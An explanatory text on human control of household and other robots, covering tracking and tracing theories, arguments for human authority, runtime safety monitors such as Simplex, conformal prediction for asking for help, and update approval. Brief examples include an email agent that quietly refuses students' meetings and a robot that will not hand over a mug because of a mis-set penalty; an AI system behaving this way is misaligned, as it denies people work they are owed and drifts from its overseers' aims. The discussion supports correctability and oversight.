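The robot failed completely under the strongest blur. With the mildest lighting change, it had only one fewer success overall, but 13 of the 80 trials ended differently. Some of them might have done so if simply repeated, as Cowling's did. Either way, the robot's behaviour was much less stable than the average suggested. An owner who changed a light bulb could find that the robot had started managing the kettle and dropping the cups, while its overall score stayed the same.

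All these evaluations mainly measure whether the robot finished its task, and a failure can be anything from standing still to breaking something. Cowling sorted 877 failed trials by type. In 282 the arm never started, in 79 it knocked the ball out of play, and in 48 it collided with the basket, the table or a camera. A success rate counts all these failures equally, but only some of them could have injured a person working next to the arm.

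## What human control means and why people should keep it

If a new light bulb can change which chores a robot fails at, the robot's owner cannot fully predict what it will do. She may still control it in other senses, because "control" has at least four meanings.

Formal authority is the right to decide. The woman who owns the hot-drink robot has authority over its goals and permissions. Causal influence is the ability to change what the robot does, with or without the right to do so. A grandchild standing in the hallway has a lot of causal influence, even without formal authority. The ability to predict means knowing roughly what the robot will do next. The ability to intervene in time means noticing a problem, deciding what to do and acting before the harm happens. If the robot is a metre from somebody's feet and moving towards them at half a metre per second, all of this has to happen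 within two seconds.

Someone can have authority over a decision without being able to intervene in it. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* describes an imagined drone that predicts that a vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds and asks its operator to approve a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. The drone, having received no reply, fires with one second left and kills six noncombatants. The article argues that asking only whether the operator had control is a mistake. Somebody must also have decided, long before, that the drone could fire without an answer.

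### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, credits it to Richard Moyes of Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons. In 2013 Article 36 called for meaningful human control over every individual attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, say the phrase succeeded partly because governments and the public can understand it without technical knowledge. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control" instead. Wood suspects that some states found the older phrase too political.

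For some years nobody had a detailed theory of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built one from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for their actions only if their decision process responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but be unable to act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else installed. The paper treats a robot as part of the process through which people act, and turns the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

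The tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably and verifiably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This applies however many layers of software and machinery separate the people from the result. "Reasons" is a broad term here and includes goals, plans, values and social norms. "Responsive" has a more exact meaning, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For the hot-drink robot, it comes to three conditional statements:

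- If a person were in the robot's path, the robot would register a person.
- If nobody were in its path, it would not register one.
- If the relevant human reasons were different, the robot would behave differently to suit them. For example, it would stay out of the living room if its owner wanted quiet for a sleeping grandchild.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) calls tracking facts "world-tracking" and tracking people's purposes and instructions "reason-tracking". A system can give right answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They do not require a system to be perfect, so people still have to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

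The tracing condition concerns people. At least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system must meet both of these requirements:

- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold its effects against them because of their role.

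At least one person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody in that case both knows about the danger and feels obliged to prevent it.

Both conditions are necessary for meaningful control, but a system that meets them can still be used to do wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it and is guilty of a crime. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. They may be an operator's, a designer's or a legislator's, so two people who accept the condition can still disagree about whether a robot meets it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) therefore describes tracking as not value-neutral, and Santoni de Sio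 and van den Hoven agree.

### Three cases

In the simplest kind of robotic surgery, a surgeon moves a pair of hand controls and a robotic arm copies the movements inside the patient. The surgeon has all four kinds of control. The system tracks the surgeon's reasons because the arm would stop if the surgeon saw bleeding and wanted to stop, though this depends on the camera showing the bleeding. Tracing is also easy because the surgeon has trained on the machine and knows the patient will hold them responsible.

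The tracking condition also explains why a surgeon needs to be able to override a program that keeps the instrument out of certain regions. If the program protects a major artery and the artery tears, it will block the instrument from the place where the surgeon has to clamp. The program is still responding to a human reason, the designer's wish to protect arteries, but that reason no longer fits the circumstances.

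In the second case, one person at a desk supervises twenty delivery robots that drive themselves along pavements. If the supervisor looks at each camera feed for three seconds in turn, each robot goes unwatched for 57 seconds out of every minute. At 1.5 metres per second, a robot covers about 85 metres in that time. The supervisor has authority over all twenty robots but can intervene promptly with only one or two.

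On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, human control requires the robots themselves to respond to what pedestrians, the city and the company care about, which they can do even when nobody is watching. Suppose a robot waiting on a dropped kerb stops a wheelchair user from getting off the road. If its software cannot register that it is blocking someone, the wheelchair user's need does not affect its behaviour, and the robot fails the tracking condition. The tracing condition may also fail, because the engineers may know about the weakness but assume that the supervisor will deal with it, while the supervisor assumes that the robots recognise wheelchairs.

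The company could improve the software, but it could also make the robots' job easier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that separate lanes could bring a vehicle under meaningful control even if it cannot safely mix with cyclists. Similarly, the company could stop its robots from waiting on dropped kerbs and tell the supervisor exactly what the robots cannot recognise.

In the third case, a remote operator guides a household robot using a blurred video feed that arrives half a second late. At one metre per second, the robot moves half a metre before the operator sees where it was. If a cat were lying on the dark carpet, the operator would not know. The operator and robot together fail the tracking condition because the cat's presence would not change what they do. They fail it even though the operator decides every movement, which is usually described as having a human in the loop.

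The result of tracing depends on what the operator knew. An operator who sees that the picture is too poor and drives on anyway is responsible for that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, as a pilot should before entering the cockpit. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. If the screen shows a smooth picture and hides the delay, whoever designed it that way may be responsible. A person who steers every movement can therefore have less meaningful control than a company whose robots drive themselves with good detectors and sensible limits.

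### Criticisms and later versions

Wood objects that the tracking condition is too strict. Suppose the owner of an office thermostat sets it to 72°F, forgetting that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and needs a warmer room. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's need, yet it seems odd to conclude that the owner has no control over it. A smarter thermostat that learns to adjust the room to the owner's comfort does not help, because it will turn the heat down when the owner wears a thick sweater and make the colleague even colder. In Wood's view, the owner has control but has used it carelessly.

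In Wood's view, control depends on the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a machine follows, rather than the "firing loop", in which the machine carries them out. "Policy" here means rules set by people, not a robot's learned policy. If an anti-tank weapon cannot tell tanks from bulldozers, a commander can restrict it to places without construction sites or farms, or use it only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. The weapon then carries out the commander's will, even though nobody can recall it.

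Wood contrasts this with machines that take over the user's will. An officer who approves every target a program recommends, without really thinking about it, makes all the final decisions but has very little control. The same could happen to the owner of the hot-drink robot if her tablet offers three routes and she always taps the top one.

This dispute is partly about where to place a fault. In the thermostat case, Wood blames the owner, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also ask whether the owner and the thermostat together form a well-designed system. Wood's approach seems better suited to simple tools, whose behavior users can foresee, and is harder to apply to learning robots. Wood assumes that users understand a machine well enough to foresee its effects with reasonable accuracy, and so excludes machines that keep learning in the field. A robot with frozen weights meets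 this requirement only if its users also know how it behaves in conditions like theirs.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes almost the opposite position. It argues that the unpredictability of self-learning weapons need not rule out their use under restricted conditions, but that weapons with no human supervision should be illegal. Even in the most thoroughly debated case, philosophers disagree about whether learning or the absence of a supervisor is the greater threat to control. *Meaningful human control* (2021) had already noted that authors who agree on the need for human control often disagree about what makes it meaningful.

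Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises a different problem. Weighing the relevant reasons often does not point to an action, although the tracking condition assumes that it will. Joseph Raz's example is a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither may be better, but they are not exactly equal, since a slightly higher salary in law would not settle the choice. A robot facing such options will still do something, perhaps because of a default that an engineer chose without much thought. Kozlovski examines three proposals for deciding which reasons a system should track, finds that none solves the problem, and leaves a solution to later work.

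One of the three proposals sorts reasons by how close they are to an action. A proximal reason is immediate and narrow, such as the need to brake now. A distal reason is broader and more remote, such as the plan to get home safely. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested that a proximal reason should never override a more distal one, so a car should refuse a sharp turn that its driver wants if the turn would cause a collision.

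Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build on this distinction in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They discuss a software agent that handles a research leader's correspondence and turns down meetings, each time for a good reason. Over a week, most of the refusals affect students, whom the research leader is committed to supervising. No single refusal would have revealed the problem. A care robot could go wrong in the same way. Each cup of tea it brings saves the owner a tiring walk to the kitchen, but after six months she may have lost the strength to walk there.

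Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down the terms of the delegation before the system starts. The document states the system's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values that should guide it in unclear cases, and when it must hand control back to a human. The person later reviews whole stretches of the system's behaviour and revises the document. They argue that people should postpone using a high-risk system if the technology cannot support this process. *Meaningful human command* (2023) makes a related proposal for weapons, in which commanders set directives before deployment.

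*Crisis Governance at the Joints* extends control to purposes, operating limits, review and "morally significant classifications", which would include what a person detector counts as a person. Other researchers have begun to measure control. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares data on how people handle partially automated cars with their own reports to see how well the two agree. This matters because drivers could feel in control of a car when they are not.

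### Arguments for human authority

These theories describe control but do not explain why people should keep it. Capurro gave one reason when Weng (2017), in *Quest for Roboethics*, asked about ethics in robot design. Capurro argues that nobody can foresee every situation, so the rules people fix for a robot will leave some out. In those situations the robot still has only its rules, whereas people can be creative because they are not bound by fixed rules. Capurro concludes that people should use robots where they can rule out unforeseen situations as far as possible, and that any dilemma a robot faces elsewhere is a dilemma for the people who fixed its rules.

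How far this argument applies to learning robots depends on how well a particular robot copes with unfamiliar situations. Learning robots do not depend on a list of rules, and a vision-language-action model may respond sensibly to an object that no engineer thought of. But frozen weights are also fixed in advance, by training data instead of written rules, and robots often do much worse when conditions change. Capurro accepts that human decisions can end just as tragically as a robot's. The argument favours people mainly when they have time to think, because a person with half a second to react has no time to be creative.

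Amanda Sharkey's *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2020) argues that people should keep robots out of jobs that require judging ambiguous social situations, because robots lack the moral competence to do so. Such situations have no single correct answer, as when someone must decide when to stop a child from doing something or whether to serve a customer another drink. Moral competence includes a grasp of social norms and the ability to explain a moral decision. Sharkey does not object to machines doing work that requires no moral judgement, such as a cash machine paying out the right amount.

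Others would rather give robots the moral competence they lack. Wendell Wallach and James Moor favour developing machines with partial moral abilities, and Bertram Malle thinks morally competent robots could become trustworthy carers and teachers. Sharkey's evidence is also old, since the article first appeared in 2017. One of its examples is a robot that had to save two other robots from falling into a hole, and sometimes wavered between them because it had no way to choose. Today's language models can discuss such a dilemma fluently.

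However, Baum and colleagues cite a study by Kilov and co-authors in which language models did well on clearly presented moral problems but struggled to identify the morally relevant details in noisy descriptions. A robot in a living room has to do the harder task. Sharkey's premise therefore still has some support, though better robots could make it false. Sharkey also doubts that a machine that has no living body and cannot feel pain or regret could develop a morality at all. Better test results would not remove that doubt, but it is less clear why it should matter if the robot behaved well.

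A third argument starts from the people a robot affects. If a delivery robot knocks a man down, he can reasonably ask why it was on that pavement and why somebody thought the risk acceptable. A printout of sensor readings does not justify exposing him to that risk. Only a person can give reasons and stand by them, so a person should be behind the decision. Baum and colleagues add that certain roles carry a duty to guard against certain harms, as a driver must guard against collisions. Someone who puts an autonomous system to work fulfils this duty by setting, inspecting and revising the terms on which it acts. That person must answer for the results even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. Answering for the results means giving reasons for them, and does not by itself imply blame.

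Putting a person in charge does not guarantee that they can explain a decision, though. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an imagined manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of a program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds for trusting it. He cannot see how it works, so he cannot tell the applicant why she was rejected, even though he made the decision. The best reply to this objection is that Herbert was the wrong person to ask or had the wrong tools. The applicant still deserves an explanation, and whoever chose the program should have made sure that somebody could give one.

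People also have an interest in running their own lives. Kozlovski imagines a gambling addict who tells a self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The trip is a terrible idea, but it would seem wrong for the car to refuse. The argument is that competent adults may make their own choices, including bad ones, and that a machine that picks their goals takes some of those choices away. This argument is especially persuasive when reasons do not settle which option to choose. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that in such cases people shape who they are by committing to one option. If a care robot decides whether its owner spends the afternoon walking or writing letters, she loses a small chance to shape who she is.

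The gambler's child might disagree, and some owners cannot judge their own interests. Susan and Michael Anderson programmed a small humanoid robot to decide whether to remind a patient to take medicine and whether to report a refusal. Their earlier program had worked out from example cases the rule that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and would cause harm or a severe loss of benefit. Some such exceptions are surely right. But each type of exception needs a justification, and patients can more easily dispute a rule that people have adopted openly than one hidden in a robot's settings.

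The last argument assumes only that people make mistakes. An engineer who sets a penalty of 1,000 points for touching a person may find that the hot-drink robot will not hand over a mug, because the owner's fingers might brush its gripper. Some such errors appear only once the robot is in use, and a capable robot with a wrong goal does more damage the longer it runs. Somebody must therefore be able to change the goal. Baum and colleagues call this modifiability, and require corrections to reach the system reliably and soon. They think oversight cannot work if every correction means retraining the whole system.

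People who can correct a robot can also make it behave badly. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield programmed a robot to help another robot, which stood in for a human, find the right target in a shell game. They then made one version that got there first and blocked the other robot's way, and another that deliberately misdirected it. They concluded that it was just as possible to make a robot unethical as to make it ethical. An abusive relative could misuse a care robot's settings, and a well-meaning one could make them worse. Makers can reduce the danger by limiting who may change what and recording changes. A robot that nobody could correct would be safer only if its makers had got its goals right the first time.

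### The case that human control costs lives

A robot that did better than people would challenge all five arguments. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner hypothesize that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. Such a weapon need not protect itself, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It would not act out of anger or misread a situation to fit its expectations, and it could combine information from many sensors faster than a person could. If the hypothesis is right, requiring a soldier to make every decision to fire would lead to the deaths of civilians whom a robot would have spared.

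The parallel argument for vehicles is more uncomfortable, because nobody intends the deaths. If driving software caused fewer deaths per kilometre than human drivers, a law requiring human drivers would lead to the deaths of some of the people it was meant to protect, and knowing that a human had made the mistake would hardly comfort their families.

Keeping a supervisor with an override does not necessarily solve the problem. Let *r* be the share of the software's decisions that are harmful, *c* the share of these that the supervisor catches, and *w* the share of good decisions that the supervisor wrongly overrides. If each wrong override does as much harm as an uncaught error, supervision helps only when

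r · c > (1 − r) · w

Suppose the software makes 100 harmful decisions in 100,000. The supervisor catches half of them but also wrongly overrides one good decision in 500, causing harm each time. The supervisor then prevents 50 harms and causes about 200, so the total rises from 100 to about 250. To reduce the total, the supervisor would have to override fewer than about one good decision in 2,000. Improving on the software gets harder as it becomes safer. If it made a tenth as many harmful decisions and the supervisor still caught half, the limit would be about one in 20,000.

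This is a serious argument, but it depends on the robot being better under the conditions in which people use it. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged that their design assumed the robot could identify targets, which the technology of the time could not do in most situations. Andreas Matthias objected that many military rules are too unclear for a program to follow. For example, a rule for troops in Kosovo allowed minimum force against someone about to endanger life if there was no other way to prevent it. Applying this rule requires judging what that person intends.

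People must also decide what "better" means. If software halved total road deaths but killed more wheelchair users, whether it was better would depend on the measure, and driving more kilometres would not show which measure to use.

Some opponents reject the comparison. The Holy See has argued that it is wrong to let a machine control life and death, however advanced the machine is. Anyone who holds this view must accept that it may lead to more deaths. The view seems easier to defend for weapons, which are designed to kill, than for cars.

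### Which decisions each argument covers

The arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different levels of the decision hierarchy.

| Argument | Decisions that it gives people a reason to keep | Decisions that it can leave to a program |
|---|---|---|
| Rules meet unforeseen situations | Where to use the robot; what to do when it is stuck and can safely wait | Fast movements and reflexes |
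| Robots lack moral competence | Whether to use a robot in a job that needs social judgement; whether it may restrain or report someone | Routine plans and movements |
| Somebody must be able to answer | Deployment, permissions and the acceptable level of risk | Single movements, if a person can justify the terms on which the robot acts |
| Users should direct their own lives | Goals and permissions, and those parts of the plan that the user cares about | Details that do not matter to the user |
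| Mistaken goals must stay correctable | Changes to goals, rewards and learned behaviour | Actions between one correction and the next |

The argument that robots should make decisions because they perform better applies mainly to movements and reflexes, where people are slow. It can also apply to higher-level decisions, for instance if a program plans safer routes than a dispatcher, but it gives no basis for deciding where to send the robot or what to count as harm. Even Arkin and colleagues' design lets a weapon fire only while somebody has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility.

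None of the arguments for human authority requires a person to approve every movement. Approving single actions makes most sense when the action is grave and there is time to think, as with a planned strike or the first cut of an operation. Some low-level settings, such as the person detector's threshold, also deserve human attention because they involve a choice about values. The owner cannot adjust the threshold every time the robot crosses the room, but somebody should choose it deliberately and be ready to defend the choice to her.

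Authority over a robot's goals gives people control only to the extent that the lower levels of its decision hierarchy follow those goals. If an owner forbids the robot to enter her bedroom but its learned policy sometimes takes it there anyway, she has the right to decide where it goes but not much control over it.

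## Designing robots that people can limit, correct and stop

The simplest way to keep the hot-drink robot out of the bedroom is to put the rule in a short fixed program that the learned policy cannot change. The program compares each of the policy's wheel commands with a map and blocks any that would take the robot through the bedroom door. Engineers have several other ways to make people's decisions binding on the lower levels of the decision hierarchy, but each depends on conditions that may not hold in a real home or warehouse.

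### Fixed limits around learned modules

A maker can confine learning to the tasks that need it, such as finding people in camera images, and set fixed limits on speed, force and operating area in a layer above the learned modules. If the maker caps the hot-drink robot's speed at 1 m/s, the cap holds whatever the policy has learned.

Weak motors are better still, because no software fault can make them stronger. In Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, Brad Porter of the robot maker Cobot describes wheeled machines that move at walking speed and have no crushing grip. Low speed helps a lot because a robot's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact to a quarter.

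Such limits only work for harms that engineers can express in quantities the robot measures. A robot that moves slowly and gently can still hand a scalding mug to a three-year-old. An area limit also depends on the robot's estimate of its own position, so an error of 30 cm in that estimate shifts the boundary by 30 cm. Blocking a command can put the robot in a situation that its policy wasn't trained on. If no demonstrator ever stopped at an invisible line in a doorway, the policy may keep sending the same blocked command.

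Learned modules also need a way to report that they have no usable answer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a perception module pass on its uncertainty, its evidence and the conditions under which its output is reliable, and report "unknown" when those conditions fail. Without these reports, the programs that use its output treat a doubtful guess as a fact. If steam from the mug has fogged the camera, the hot-drink robot should slow down rather than act as if the room were empty.

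### Keeping a safe distance

A robot that detects a person ahead keeps moving while its software reacts, and then while it brakes. If its speed is *v*, its reaction time *t* and its braking *a*, it needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 1 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 s and braking of 2 m/s², the hot-drink robot travels 0.30 m before it starts to brake and 0.25 m while braking, or 0.55 m in total.

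A gap of 0.55 m is enough if the person is standing still. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 1.28 m in the 0.8 seconds the robot takes to stop, so it has to start reacting when they are 1.83 m apart. Few hallways allow that much room. A robot moving at 0.3 m/s would need only about 0.83 m, nearly all of it because of the person's movement. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, calls the required gap the protective separation distance. In the definition that Certifico reproduces, the gap is measured from any moving hazardous part, so an outstretched arm counts as well as the base.

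If the brakes perform as expected, this calculation ensures that the robot has stopped by the time the two meet, but the person can still walk into it. On a wet kitchen floor, braking might drop to 1 m/s², and the robot would then need 0.80 m to stop for someone standing still. Braking harder makes a spill more likely when the robot is carrying an open mug of tea. At 2 m/s², the surface of the tea tilts by about 11 degrees, which raises it roughly 8 mm at the front of a mug 8 cm wide, and sloshing can raise it further.

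The reaction time starts only once the detector has found the person. If the detector takes half a second longer than expected, the robot needs another half metre to stop. Near a blind corner, it has to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see. With 0.3 m of clear view, its top speed should be about 0.65 m/s, even if it only has to allow for people standing still.

### A simple controller under a learned one

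Stopping distances are also the basis of a more general safeguard, the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a learned policy, normally drives the robot. A simpler backup controller can keep the robot safe, though it may do the job badly. A decision module, or monitor, chooses between them.

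The hot-drink robot's monitor might work through these steps ten times a second:

1. The learned policy proposes a command, such as continuing at 1 m/s.
2. The monitor estimates the robot's position and speed, with a margin for measurement error.
3. It calculates every state the robot could reach before the next check if it followed the command.
4. It tests whether the backup controller could still bring the robot to a safe stop from each of those states.
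5. If so, it passes the command to the motors. If even one state fails the test, the backup controller takes over immediately.

Let S be the set of states from which the backup controller can keep the robot safe, and R(x, u) the set of states the robot could reach from state *x* under command *u* before the next check. The monitor accepts *u* only if every state in R(x, u) is also in S.

Suppose a person is standing 0.70 m ahead of the robot and, for simplicity, that the measurements are exact. In the next tenth of a second, the robot would move 0.10 m, leaving 0.60 m. It needs 0.55 m to stop, so the monitor accepts the command. At the next check, continuing would leave only 0.50 m, so the backup controller takes over at 0.60 m and stops the robot 5 cm short of the person. A monitor that waited until the gap was below 0.55 m would act too late.

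The guarantee follows by induction. If the robot starts in S, every command that the monitor accepts leaves it in S, and the backup controller keeps it there after a switch. This holds however badly the learned policy performs, so nobody has to prove anything about the policy. Formal verification scales badly to very large networks such as vision-language-action models, so Zheng and colleagues recommend putting a Simplex layer around these models.

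Engineers have applied backup safety controllers well beyond slow indoor robots. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that switches an autonomous vehicle to a safety controller when the places the vehicle could reach overlap with an obstacle or with the places another vehicle could reach. Some fighter jets have a system called Auto GCAS, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup controller as a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up.

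A living room may have no single manoeuvre that is always safe, but engineers can check a backup controller's plan while the robot is running. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that such checks can replace verifying the controller in advance. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally issued unsafe commands, yet the architecture provably prevented collisions. The robot needs enough computing power to finish the check in time, and it must always have an earlier safe plan to fall back on.

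Simplex can make a robot too cautious. Engineers can usually certify only part of the region from which the robot could recover, and the learned policy cannot use the rest. If the hot-drink robot is certified for wet floors, it will brake early on dry carpet too. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) reduce this loss for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system builds the safe region during operation to suit the current context, and chooses among several backup controllers. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by behaviour cloning.

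Shielding replaces individual commands and otherwise leaves the learned policy in control. If the policy outputs a speed of 1 m/s but the safe limit is 0.4 m/s, the shield can send 0.4 m/s to the motors. This interrupts the task less than a full handover. Safety filters correct commands by solving an optimisation problem as the robot moves. However, Jäger and colleagues note that these filters can cause chattering, in which the commands switch rapidly back and forth.

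After a handover, someone or something has to decide when the learned policy may take control again. In the traditional design, the backup controller stays in charge, so the hot-drink robot would stand in the hallway until someone restarted it. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a rule for handing control back to the policy and used the policy's unsafe commands to retrain it. The researchers tested this on a ground rover crossing an obstacle field and on a controller for an artificial pancreas. Retraining may reduce the number of handovers, but it also changes the policy while the robot is in use.

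The weakest point of a Simplex system is often the information it receives. If the monitor and the learned policy share a person detector that mistakes a child for a cushion, the monitor will let the robot continue, even if its own logic is sound. A separate laser scanner or a bumper would help because it can fail in different ways. The backup controller also prevents only the outcomes that someone has specified. Engineers can define a collision fairly easily, but it is much harder to define when a robot should not wake someone to bring them tea.

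### Asking for help

A robot can bring the wrong cup without breaking any rule about speed or distance. If its owner asks for "my cup" and there are two on the counter, the robot could ask which one she means. A rule such as asking whenever confidence is below 80% may be unreliable, because the confidence values of neural networks often do not match how often the networks are right. Conformal prediction uses recorded cases to correct for this mismatch.

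Engineers first collect *n* calibration cases in which they know the right option. For each case, they calculate a score, 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the right option, so a high score means the model did badly. They choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. In use, the robot keeps every option for which 1 minus the confidence is at most q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it, and otherwise it asks a person for help.

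With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.85, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.15. Suppose it gives the blue mug 0.55, the white cup 0.30, a glass 0.10 and a vase 0.05. It keeps only the mug and the cup, so it asks its owner which of the two they mean. In 2023 researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind built a system of this kind, KnowNo, for robots that plan with language models. In one of their examples, the robot was told to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there was a metal bowl and a plastic one.

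The coverage guarantee is

P(the right option is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than q. This assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally probable. The cases the robot meets in use must therefore resemble the calibration cases, and a distribution shift can break the guarantee without changing the robot's confidence.

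Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the robot acts without asking in 20% of cases and all the errors fall there, a 10% error rate over all cases means that half of these unassisted actions are wrong. The 90% is also an average, so the robot may do much worse in a household with unusual crockery. Errors also add up over a task. If a task has five independent decisions, each with a 90% chance of keeping the right option, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%, so engineers should calibrate on whole tasks.

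A poor model can meet the guarantee by keeping nearly every option and constantly asking a person to choose. The method also relies on that person answering correctly and in time. Above all, the robot must be able to wait safely. The hot-drink robot can safely stand still while its owner thinks, but a robot halfway across a road cannot.

### Testing and approving updates

Test results and calibration apply to one set of weights, so an update can invalidate both. The maker should treat new weights as a new version, test them against the old ones and have a named person approve them before any customer's robot installs them. Robots can enforce the approval by rejecting any update without the maker's digital signature.

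Average scores are not enough to compare the old and new versions, because an update could alter individual results while barely changing the total, as the mild lighting change did in the RoboCasa-Shift trials. Testers should therefore run both versions on the same tasks and look at each task that the new one has started to fail. They also need a standard for release. Vallor and Bekey (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-learning Robots*, suggest that responsible makers would ideally release a learning robot only when its failure rate in controlled tests is markedly lower than the average person's. A new version could meet this demanding standard and still be worse than the old one.

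Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. Suppose a maker with 1,000 hot-drink robots sends new weights to 20 of them for a week. At four trips a day, they make 560 trips. If the update causes a failure on one trip in 200, the chance of at least one failure that week is 94%. If it causes a scald on one trip in 100,000, the chance of at least one scald is about 0.6%. Staged release therefore catches common faults early but will probably miss rare ones, including some of the worst.

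It also makes the first 20 households test subjects. Vallor and Bekey raise this problem for self-driving cars, whose buyers accept the risk while pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to it. Similarly, the owner of a hot-drink robot may have agreed to join a test programme when her visitors have not.

Each robot should keep its previous software version after an update so that it can be restored within minutes. Restoring it cannot undo an injury, and may bring back the fault or security hole that the update fixed. The old version may also be unable to read maps saved by the new one. If robots keep learning in customers' homes, the maker has no common version to approve. The maker could instead store regular copies of each robot's weights, run a fixed set of tests on them and restore an earlier copy if the results get worse. Between tests, fixed speed limits and a Simplex monitor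 would restrict what an untested policy could do.

### Safeguards with conflicting assumptions

Safeguards that work separately can fail when combined. According to the ETHICBOTS project, one cause is that modules in the same robot may rely on inconsistent assumptions about the world.

The hot-drink robot's monitor, for example, is designed for braking of 2 m/s² and hands over to the backup controller when a person is 0.60 m away. Suppose another team, responsible for spills, has limited braking to 0.8 m/s². The robot now needs about 0.93 m to stop. It travels 0.30 m before it starts braking and reaches the person at about 0.72 m/s, still carrying hot tea. Neither team's tests caught the problem, because the monitor was tested in a simulator with the original brakes and the spill limit was tested with full mugs in an empty room.

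One remedy is to write a contract for each module, stating what the module assumes about the others and what it guarantees in return. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) builds such contracts into the switching rules, so that each component can hand over to its backup when it is at risk of breaking its guarantee. In the braking example, the monitor's contract would assume braking of at least 2 m/s², while the spill module's would guarantee braking of at most 0.8 m/s². A program could detect the contradiction before anyone built the robot.

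Contracts only help with assumptions that somebody has written down, and people may not think to specify that the floor must be dry. The robot can check some assumptions during use, for instance by measuring how quickly it actually slows down. Testing the complete robot is still necessary. Zheng and colleagues stress that a good benchmark score for one model does not show that the whole system will fail safely.

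### Stopping a robot that balances

Emergency stops also often rest on the assumption that a machine without power is harmless. This is roughly true of the hot-drink robot, although its arm might drop the mug. A two-legged humanoid needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person who pressed the button.

A category 0 stop cuts a robot's power at once, while a category 1 stop brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting the power. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that a category 1 stop gives a humanoid time to stop without falling over.

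A safeguard can introduce a new danger, as happened with Digit, the warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics. The company's *Built for the Real World* reports that the third-generation robot initially had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but the robot would fall if it lost communication with that controller. Later, the company put a safety controller on board, a separate industrial computer that can step in if the main software makes a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop that works even when the robot loses its connection. Even with these changes, Agility kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers.

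In September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a robot designed to work near people without barriers. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes how the robot moves out of the way, stops or sits down when someone approaches. Sitting gives it something like the safe resting state that a wheeled robot already has. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, contrasts these graded responses with a switch that turns the robot off.

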